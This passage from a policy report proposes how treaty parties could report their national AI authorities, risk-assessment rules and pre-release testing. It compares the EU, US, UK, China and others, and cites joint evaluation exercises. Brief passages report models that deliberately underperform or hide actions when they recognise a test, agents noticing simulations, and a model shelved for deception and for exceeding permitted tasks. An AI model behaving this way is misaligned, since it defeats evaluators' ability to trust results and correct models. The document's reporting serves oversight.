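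Parties have complied with the two duties at very different rates. By the late 2010s, nearly all of the 193 parties had designated a National Authority, but only about 60% had reported laws that covered all the main requirements. A question about legal powers would have revealed this gap, which a list of agency names would not have shown.

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the rules under which 196 countries tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that could cross borders. Each country must have a National IHR Focal Point that WHO can reach at any hour, and all have designated one. In 2011 the committee that reviewed the response to the H1N1 influenza pandemic found that some focal points lacked the authority to send WHO information about emergencies in time. Ten years later the committee that reviewed the COVID-19 response also found that focal points often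 had too little standing in their own governments to get information from other ministries.

In 2024, governments eventually amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) to add a National IHR Authority, which coordinates how a country carries out the regulations. The amendments have been in force for most parties since September 2025. One body may serve as both the Authority and the National IHR Focal Point, but the country has to say who fills each role. An AI treaty can distinguish the two roles in its first reporting form and avoid a similar delay.

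The EU's AI Act has the closest existing requirement to name the agencies responsible for AI. Under *Article 70*, each member state must designate at least two kinds of national authority, tell the European Commission which bodies they are and what they do, and name a single point of contact. The deadline was 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, only 9 of the 27 states had designated both kinds, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Another 12 had only draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities, and 6 had designated neither. These 18 states missed the deadline even though the Commission can take them to court for it.

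All 27 states, however, had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, probably because those bodies already existed, whereas the other authorities often needed a new law to give them the job. If states had only been required to describe their authorities, the six that had designated none of the other authorities could have complied on time by writing "none".

Someone also has to keep the list current. The European Commission's list of contact points, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, had 8 entries in April 2026, 3 of them awaiting final adoption. It gave no contact point for Denmark or Finland, although both already had laws in force that named theirs.

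### Six fields a statement could include

| Field | What the state would report | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name and contact | The body that other governments should contact | Name, address, telephone number |
| Legal basis | The law or decision that created each body, and the law that gives it power over frontier developers | Citations, or "none" |
| Power to demand information | Whether the body can compel a developer to answer, and the maximum penalty for refusing | Yes or no, an amount, a citation |
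| Power to delay or forbid | Whether the body can delay, restrict or forbid a model under any law, and whether before release, after it or both | Yes or no, a category, a citation |
| Staff and budget | People and money assigned to frontier models on a fixed date | Two numbers |
| Independence | Whether the body must also promote the AI industry | Yes or no, a citation |

The responsible agency's name and contact details are the easiest items for a state to report. They reveal almost nothing about how states' policies differ, but they belong on the form because a government that finds a dangerous flaw in a foreign model needs to know whom to call right away.

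Many states will need to cite two legal bases, one for the agency's creation and one for its powers. The Commission founded the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), but the office's enforcement role comes from the AI Act. CAISI has no statute of its own, though a House committee advanced a bill in June that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Readers who see "none" listed as the legal basis will know that a minister could close or rename the body without asking the legislature.

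Citing a law does not establish that it grants the claimed power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the export rules let the Commerce Department license access to Anthropic's models, and only a court could settle this. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

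The power to demand reports or models from companies and the power to restrict models need separate questions because a government may have one without the other. In June the United States restricted two models. Yet Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck argued, in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, that existing national security laws offered no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit models for review. California can require reports but cannot stop a release.

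The EU and South Korea would both answer "yes" if asked whether they can demand information from AI providers, but their maximum fines for refusing differ greatly. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the 3% maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion. In South Korea, the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Readers would need these amounts to judge how hard it is for a large company to refuse.

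The most important words in the question about delaying or forbidding a model are "under any law". If the question had covered only AI laws, an American official could have truthfully answered in May 2026 that none allowed the government to block a model. A month later, it emerged that export rules gave the government that power. Even a question about any law will miss informal pressure. Transformer describes how the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although the executive order of 2 June set up only voluntary vetting (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). A treaty will probably have to leave this gap, because no government will report pressure applied in a telephone call and no outsider could check it.

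Staff and budget figures can vary with what is counted. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer gives about $15 million and puts the British budget at almost six times that. The American figures differ because Transformer includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

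Headcounts vary in the same way. The European Commission's website says the AI Office has more than 125 staff, while a commissioner told the European Parliament that it had more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Fortune (2026) reported in July that 38 more people were joining. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It is probably fairer to compare that target with the 40 in the safety unit than with the full 140, which would make it look nearly met. The form would have to specify which staff to count. Even then, a large budget may reflect a large country, so budget and staff figures are more useful to a secretariat that offers help than to a reader comparing policies.

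Independence from industry promotion is the weakest candidate for a reporting question. The AI Office promotes AI innovation as well as enforcing the rules. CAISI's mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology, and South Korea's science ministry promotes the industry it supervises. If nearly every state answers "yes" when asked whether its agency also promotes industry, the question distinguishes few of them. Most evidence of dependence is also informal. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, and ABC News reported in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither fact would appear in an answer about the agency's legal mandate.

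### Several bodies in one country

If a treaty's reporting form let states name only one responsible agency, some governments would have to give a misleading answer. Ireland has 15 authorities that supervise AI systems under the AI Act. The United States could name CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) or the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the June order gives the NSA a central role. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the force may also let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation.

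The form should therefore have one line per body, with the same questions on every line, and a place for the state to mark one body as its contact point. To stay short, the list could include only the contact point, any public institute that tests frontier models, and bodies with legal power over the developers of those models. This would exclude most of Ireland's 15 authorities, because they supervise products that use AI rather than the underlying models.

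Federal countries are a harder case. An American statement limited to federal law would omit the statutes written specifically for frontier developers, including those of California and New York. But the federal government opposes many state AI laws and, as CSIS describes, has set up a task force to challenge them in court, so it may not want to list them in a treaty document. When the United States joined the International Health Regulations, it entered a reservation to protect its federal system, and it would probably want one here too. A workable rule would require each country to list every relevant law in force on its territory, at any level of government, and allow it to note that it disputes one. Listing a California law would not make the federal government answerable for how California applies it.

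Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the EU's enforcement of the Act a hybrid model, shared between the Commission and the member states. But only the Commission can enforce the rules on frontier models themselves, so if the EU and all 27 member states each named an authority, a careless reader would count 28 regulators where there is one. Member states could instead select "exercised by the European Union" and leave the details to the EU's own statement.

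That answer is incomplete for products built on the models. When the same company makes a model and a chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office enforces the Act's transparency rules for the chatbot. When another company builds a chatbot on the model, a national authority usually enforces them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A treaty limited to frontier models can ignore this division. If the parties later extend it to AI agents and other products, each member state will need its own entry, and by June most of them had not finished deciding which authorities to name.

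## Describing how risks are assessed

A ministry that can block a model needs grounds for doing so, and these usually come from a risk assessment. State B, the invented country with a testing statute, requires a written assessment of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Suppose one of its developers has trained a new model and is working on the biological part:

1. It lists the risks. One is that the model could help an amateur produce a known pathogen.
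2. It sets the level at which each risk becomes unacceptable. Here, that is the point at which someone with a biology degree could succeed with the model's help but not with an internet search alone.
3. It measures the model. The model answers questions about laboratory work, and volunteers attempt harmless versions of the task with and without it. Researchers call the difference between the two groups uplift.
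4. It judges the safeguards. Specialists try to get dangerous answers past the model's filters.
5. It decides whether to release the model, improve the safeguards and test again, or hold the model back.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between measurement and safeguards as an if-then rule: if a model passes a risk threshold, its safeguards must meet a matching standard. A developer that never states what level of risk is unacceptable still accepts some risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell how much.

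A state could report one fact about each step of risk assessment without disclosing any company's results: which risks its rules list, who sets the unacceptable level of risk, what evidence developers must produce, whether anyone must test the safeguards, and who reviews the decision.

### What four sets of rules require

The EU's expectations are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily as one way to meet the AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models. California's duties are in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, and South Korea's are in its AI Basic Act. China's nearest equivalent is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators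 may use it as a benchmark, according to a Chinese law professor in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

| Step | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the risks | Four named risks, plus any others the developer finds | Three named risks, each with a minimum scale of harm | The Act names none | Flaws in the technology, dangers in its use, wider effects on society |
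| Set the unacceptable level | The developer, in measurable tiers | The developer, which describes how it does so | The Act sets none | Grades that depend mainly on how people use the AI |
| Measure the model | Valid and reproducible evaluations | The developer's own method, with a published summary | The developer assesses risks throughout the model's life | No single required test |
| Judge the safeguards | Improve them until the risk is acceptable | The developer describes how it reviews them | The developer must reduce the risks | Countermeasures that match the grade |
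| Decide and review | The developer decides and reports to the AI Office | The developer decides and publishes summaries | The developer reports to the science ministry | Left to regulators |

The British and US federal governments would answer "none" at every step.

In both the EU and California, developers decide what level of risk is unacceptable, but the EU requires more of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which quotes the Code at length, shows that signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must repeat the assessment process until every risk they have identified is acceptable. They then send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market, according to the law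 firm BCLP. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it "approaches" thresholds, safeguards and the decision to release. A developer can meet that duty by describing a very permissive approach, although it must then follow what it wrote.

China grades AI risk by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of use. The 2025 framework had five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Unlike European tiers, which apply to a model, these grades apply largely to a use, so the same model could receive a low grade in a small translation app and a high one in a hospital. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, add that TC260, the committee that published the framework, left each sector's regulators to adapt the grades.

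China may soon be able to give firmer answers about how risks are assessed. *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (China Briefing, 2026) describes a draft national standard for grading applications that appeared in July. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began building a safety benchmark the same month, covering concerns such as data leaks and false output.

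### The same word for different duties

Two governments could both truthfully tick a box marked "cyber" even though their rules cover different risks. Suppose a criminal asks a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, then carries out the attack himself. The EU Code covers this under "cyber offence", which includes making attacks easier for malicious people. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it probably wouldn't cover this case, because the criminal is closely involved.

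The EU, California and China use "loss of control" differently. In the EU Code, it means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it extends to models that improve themselves or build other models. In California's SB 53, the model must evade the control of its developer or user, and the risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. China's 2025 framework covered loss of human control too, but Sheehan and Singer also quote its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. That warning is about terrorists, and the EU and California would classify it as a weapons risk.

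The term "third party" also covers two different duties. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU Code requires independent outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. SB 53 requires a large developer only to state how much it used outside evaluators, so a developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so.

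The form can avoid most of this confusion by describing events instead of using labels. For example, "Cyber" can become two boxes, one for a model that helps a person carry out a cyberattack and one for a model that carries out a cyberattack without supervision. This part of the form should not use the word "threshold", because officials who have just reported a coverage threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may enter that figure again.

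Some boxes would also be more informative than others. Of the 12 company policies that METR compared, 11 name biological weapons or a wider group that includes them, while only two name manipulation. In 11 of the 66 possible pairs, the two companies would answer a question about biological risk differently, compared with 20 pairs for a question about manipulation. If governments resemble companies in this, nearly all those with any rules will tick the biological box, and readers will learn more about how policies differ from the boxes for risks that fewer policies name.

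### How far test results move with the set-up

Even if two states require the same kind of evidence, their results may not be comparable. The best public evidence on this comes from three joint exercises by the international network of testing institutes.

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B in late 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the network was then called, chose easy public benchmarks because it wanted to study the testing rather than the model. On a set of primary-school maths problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test and 89.9% in the Singaporean one's, an error rate almost three times as high. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their software extracted the answers and how much text it allowed the model to write.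 After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test, where the model had to recognise questions that the text didn't answer, the gap was larger and nobody had made a mistake:

| Institute | Prompting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic instructions, no worked examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four worked examples | 77.5 |
| United States | Detailed instructions, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

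The American and British institutes reported margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4 points, but their scores were 9.4 points apart. A margin of error covers only chance variation within one set-up, not differences between set-ups. If a state's rules made 80 the unacceptable score for some dangerous skill, the same model would pass in two of these countries and fail in the third.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each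 of nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others graded them, and people then graded the same behaviour. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient. A state that reports "automated tests" without explaining who checks the grades leaves out something that could change a large share of the results.

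The people also sometimes disagreed with each other. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent behaved safely if it sent personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. That judgement depends partly on local law and custom, so a common method would not remove every difference.

In the other part of the exercise, institutes ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The results were more reassuring, since changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could use barely helped. More randomness in the output hurt one model but not the other. The choice of puzzle set mattered most, so the benchmark's name is the most useful detail for a state to report. However, the exercise used models available in mid-2025, and both failed most of the harder puzzles. Today's agents solve much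 harder tasks and may be more sensitive to tools and instructions.

The number of attempts matters as well. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and the second model did the same with 39. Take a puzzle that a model solves once in every ten tries on average. Its success rate is 10%, but if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

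*1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%*

An office worker who needs a correct answer the first time cares about the model's 10% success rate on a single attempt. Hackers can try repeatedly, so a ministry worried about them should care about the 65% success rate over many attempts. Two governments could each report a different one of these figures for the same model and call it the "success rate".

The three exercises also could not have compared American and Chinese methods, because China is not in the network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the United States did not take part in the third exercise and that the network does not seem to have published another since.

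### What comparisons of company policies found

When a state lets developers set the unacceptable level of risk, readers have to look for it in the companies' own policies. The policies that METR compared in December 2025 set it in very different ways, even for biological weapons. OpenAI asked whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compared its model with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search, which improve every year. xAI required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

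The OpenAI and xAI thresholds apply at different steps. OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can do and determines which safeguards it needs. xAI's is based on how often the model answers rather than refuses, so it measures the model and its safeguards together. A knowledgeable model that nearly always refuses could cross OpenAI's threshold and still meet xAI's. States should therefore specify on a treaty form whether the unacceptable level applies before or after safeguards.

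Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The reviewers acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them, and phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development.

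Other reviewers reached different rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The rankings differ largely because Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, while others also counted safety research and reports on particular models. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an update to the International AI Safety Report, warns that companies' implementation of written commitments can be mixed and is hard for outsiders to verify.

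A ranking of governments would have the same problem. Some reviewers would score the law and others would score its enforcement, and both choices would be defensible. The form can avoid this by having states report what their rules require and leaving the scoring to others.

### Three ways to answer the question

A drafter can let states describe their methods freely, give them fixed categories, or ask them to name a published method and list any departures from it. Suppose State B's ministry sets the unacceptable level for biological risk, developers must use all three kinds of evidence from the opening example, and an approved outside evaluator reviews the result. Here is a free description of that policy:

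> "Developers must assess biological risks thoroughly, using the best available science, and show that any remaining risk is acceptable before they release a model."

All of this is true, but a reader can't tell who decides what is acceptable. California could submit nearly the same sentence about a system in which the developer decides. The fixed categories are duller and more useful:

For example, a state could report that its rules name biological risks and that a ministry sets the level of risk that is unacceptable. It could also report that developers must produce evidence from question tests, trials with volunteers and attacks on safeguards, and that an approved outside evaluator reviews this evidence.

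State B now looks different from California. But another ministry could tick the same boxes and set its level at the point where a model helps experts with doctorates, rather than people with a first degree. That would be a very different policy, because a model that helps experts may still be of little use to anyone else.

For the third kind of answer, State B could name the network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026):

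> "The question tests follow the network's 2026 guidance, except that nobody checks the automatic grades against human grades. No published method covers the trials with volunteers or the attacks on safeguards."

The exception is the most valuable part because a foreign government considering accepting State B's results would know exactly what to ask about. Under the guidance, evaluators should check automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample, and the agent exercise showed how often the two differ.

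However, the guidance does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of uplift or the interpretation of results. It also allows some of the variation that caused the gap on the reading test. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but lets them vary the instructions when they want to find out the most a model can do. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still report scores several points apart. According to the AI Security Institute, the network has said that it will turn to agents next.

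A method's name also helps only readers who know the method. China would probably name its own framework or benchmark, and someone would have to compare it line by line with the network's guidance. They would have to do this only once for each pair of methods, though, and the secretariat could publish the result.

The form can use fixed categories for the named risks, the kinds of evidence, and the people who set levels and review results. For measurement, a state can name a published method and list any departures from it, or write "no published method". The unacceptable level of risk needs free text, preferably copied from the rule so that officials don't make it sound better by paraphrasing it.

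### The case against free text and the case against categories

Some would replace free text altogether with a standard scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, says that AI has "no common measuring stick", while nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories that each come with required safeguards. It would have federal agencies publish a similar scale for AI within six months. California's legislature found that developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and called for standardised ones, but SB 53 lets companies describe their approach in their own words.

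Reviewers can compare policies written in free text, as Stelling and colleagues did with 12 of them, but that team needed more than 100,000 words to explain its scores and suggestions for about 100 pages of policy. A treaty with 100 parties would need many such reviewers, and governments would contest their scores.

Others worry that fixed categories would become outdated as the science develops. Microsoft's policy, which METR quotes, defends descriptive thresholds because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still evolving. China's experience supports this view. Its committee published three versions of its framework in three years, adding employment and ethical concerns in the second and giving much more space to agents in the third. A reporting form that copied the 2024 list would soon have been out of date.

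Some of the evidence is also getting less reliable. TC260 warns that certain models deliberately perform worse or hide what they have done when they recognise a test. Seah and colleagues saw agents remark that they were in a simulation. If such behaviour becomes common, "question tests" could remain a commonly ticked box long after experts have stopped trusting the results. There is also a danger that governments will start to require a method because it has a box. NAAIMES describes a similar effect in testing, where automatic grading can draw evaluators towards skills that a machine can easily score.

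These objections apply strongly to a fixed list of tests and a common danger scale, but much less to a question about who sets the unacceptable level of risk. That question has four possible answers (the government, the developer, an outside body or nobody), and a breakthrough in testing would not add another. A drafter can therefore fix those answers for the life of the treaty and put the lists of risks and kinds of evidence in the annex, with an "other" box and a date for revising the lists.

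## Describing testing before release

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases it or puts it to use. It can stop a dangerous release only if the results arrive in time and somebody acts on them. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, lets employees use it from 15 March, gives a few chosen customers access on 1 May, and releases it to the public on 1 June. A government that reports "pre-deployment testing" of this model could mean a test by almost anyone, at almost any point in those three months.

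If a treaty required parties to report only whether anyone in their jurisdiction tests frontier models before release, the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and China could all truthfully answer yes. A question about whether the law requires the tests would distinguish the EU and China, which would answer yes, from the British and US federal governments, which would answer no.

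### Six questions with short answers

| Question | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| On what basis do tests take place? | Law; written agreement; the developer's own choice; no tests |
| Who tests? | The developer; a private evaluator; a public body (tick all that apply) |
| Before which event? | End of training; internal deployment; release to chosen partners; public release |
| How many days do testers have, and with what access? | A minimum and a maximum; the ordinary version, a version with weaker safeguards, or the model's inner workings |
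| Who can delay a release, and on what ground? | The developer alone; a named public body, with its legal ground |
| What becomes public? | Nothing; the fact of the test; a summary; full results |

The first two questions belong together, because a law can mention testing by outsiders without requiring any. California and New York only require large developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. CSIS reports that New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and dropped it from the final text. Illinois has since approved a bill, S.B. 315, that requires outside evaluation. The form should therefore ask for the legal basis separately for each kind of tester. These disputes between legislators suggest that governments will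 answer differently.

A number of days means little unless the reader knows which event it counts back from. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". For the invented model, the 30 days would start on 1 April. If they counted back from public release instead, they would start on 2 May, when the chosen customers would already have the model.

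The 30-day limit was contentious. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. Ninety days before 1 May is 31 January, a month before the invented model finishes training. The form also needs a minimum, because "up to 30 days" is only a maximum and a developer that offers two days stays within it.

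The kind of access testers have matters as much as how long they have it. A model that refuses dangerous requests may look harmless to testers who use the ordinary version. If the developer switches off the refusals, testers can see what someone who stole the model or got past its safeguards could obtain. The US testing centre's agreements can include versions with the refusals switched off, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Two institutes could each test the same model for 30 days and reach opposite conclusions because only one of them tested it without its safeguards.

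### How four governments would answer

| Question | United Kingdom | United States (federal) | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers and a voluntary framework | Law | Law, for services open to the public |
| Who tests | AI Security Institute; developers | CAISSI and security agencies; developers | Developers; outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | Providers, with checks by regulators |
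| Before which event | Usually public release | Release to trusted partners | Placing the model on the market | Opening the service to the public |
| Days and access | No legal minimum; developers agree the terms | Up to 30 days; other terms secret | No fixed number; AI Office can demand access | No fixed number; officials can ask about data and algorithms |
| Who can delay | The developer | The developer; the Commerce Department, through export controls | The developer; the Commission can request restrictions | The provider; regulators, by withholding registration |
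| What becomes public | Some results | Little; the framework is unpublished | Summaries, where they help to manage risks | Names of registered services |

The British answers are the simplest, since every one of them depends on what a developer will accept.

The EU's entry under "Who tests?" needs two lines, one for the AI Act and one for the Code of Practice. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but, as CSIS notes, its text does not require a third party to do this. Companies that sign the Code accept outside evaluators, with exceptions. The Act also does not require official approval before release. A developer that has done its tests and sent its report can put the model on the market, and the Commission can then investigate.

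China's registration rule comes closer to approval, but much of the assessment concerns the content a service produces, including political content that British or American testers would not look for. Unless the form asks on what grounds officials can delay a release, readers might assume that Chinese registration serves the same purpose as a British test of whether a model can help someone build bioweapons.

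The American answers combine three arrangements, which cover different companies and do different things.

*Testing agreements.* In May 2026 the US federal testing centre, then called CAISI, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the current administration's priorities.

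Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A model that is dangerous only because it could help make a pathogen might not be covered. The order invites developers to ask whether a model is covered, to provide access to it, and to choose its first outside users together with the government. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government's replies, and that developers can do little to challenge a designation when the standard is secret.

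On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a two-page Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees all of this. The accord creates no legal requirement, although Trump called it morally binding.

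The accord had no dates until December, when the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some with the administration. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors safety; engage an outside auditor; present a dated plan for technical controls |
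| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls; try to convene the independent board committee |

The auditors will thus be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and Stan notes that nothing fixes when they must finish. None of these dates depends on a model's release. An auditor could spend the spring reviewing how a company monitors its models in general while the company released two new ones. The accord will probably improve what outsiders know about the companies' controls, but an American official could not truthfully say that it requires outside testing before release.

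The accord and the testing agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies that CSIS counted in June as having testing agreements. A statement that "leading American developers" accept outside testing would omit these differences, so a state that relies on agreements should name the companies under each one.

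In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the companies' voluntary commitment as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. Companies can start on a voluntary commitment within weeks, while a law may take years. The six questions do not favour either approach, since "written agreement" and "law" are both complete answers.

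### Who decides when a test goes badly

Two OpenAI models show why a national statement has to say who can hold back a release.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, but at the US government's request it instead announced a preview for a small group of partners, whose identities the government knew. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the government's earlier export controls on Anthropic's models made such requests very hard to refuse. The think tank is left-leaning and critical of the administration, but a commentator on the right reached the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He had argued from the start that the voluntary programme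 was really a system of pre-approval.

Three months later, OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

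If an American official had to report whether a safety test had ever stopped a release, "yes" would be true in both cases. But readers who knew only that would probably assume the government had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, when OpenAI made that decision itself. OpenAI could in principle have chosen a lower standard, or released the model after judging that customers would accept the risk. California's law may have limited that freedom a little by holding OpenAI to its own published framework.

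The case is also evidence that developers' own tests can be useful. OpenAI gave up a planned release of a major product because of its own test results, and no outside tester is known to have forced it to. A country where only developers test may have some very good testing, but other governments cannot tell whether the next developer, or the same one under more commercial pressure, would also give up a release because of its results.

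A treaty could ask states directly, "If a developer wants to release a model and a public body objects on safety grounds, whose decision stands, and under what law?" The United Kingdom would answer that the developer's decision stands. The United States would have to cite export controls, which officials wrote for another purpose. Governments will still leave out informal pressure, but readers can sometimes compare a state's answer with what companies have said. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the request over GPT-5.6.

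The MONITOR Act, a bill from US Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If it became law, the United States would change its answer on the basis for testing from "written agreement" to "law" and list a regulator in the Commerce Department under "Who can delay?". Until then, it should mention the bill only in a follow-up about pending legislation.

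A state's report on testing before release would be particularly misleading if it mixed plans with rules. CSIS reports that in the spring Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would let developers release powerful models only after the models had been proved safe. The order that Trump signed in June ruled out mandatory licensing. A national statement written in May describing the government's plans would have been wrong within weeks.

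### Two states that both test

The hypothetical States C and D both require tests by law and publish a summary. Each could write, "Yes. Testing before release is mandatory, and the public can read the results."

| Question | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Law | Law |
| Who tests | The developer | A public institute |
| Before which event | Public release | Internal deployment |
| Days and access | No minimum; the version that the public will get | At least 20 days; a version without safeguards |
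| Who can delay | The developer | A ministry, if the model would help a novice to make a known pathogen |
| What becomes public | A summary | A summary |

They differ on four of the six questions. Now apply their laws to the model that finished training on 1 March.

In State C, the developer can wait until the last week of May to test its model. By then, its employees have used the model for more than ten weeks and the chosen customers for more than three. The public version passes because it refuses to help with pathogens. Nobody has to test what the model would do without those refusals, and the tests would come too late if somebody stole a copy in April. The developer could release the model even if it failed.

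In State D, the institute has the model from 1 March to 21 March. The developer must delay its employees' access by six days. Without the safeguards, the model gives a novice detailed and accurate help with a dangerous pathogen, so the ministry can order the developer to keep the model out of use until it finds a remedy.

State D's policy catches more in this example, but the table doesn't prove that it is better in general. An institute with ten employees may learn less in 20 days than a large developer learns in three months, and a developer in State C may choose to test early and thoroughly. State D's law also takes up every developer's time, including those whose models turn out to be harmless. The four answers give another government a list of things it would have to check before accepting either country's tests in place of its own.

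### What can be public

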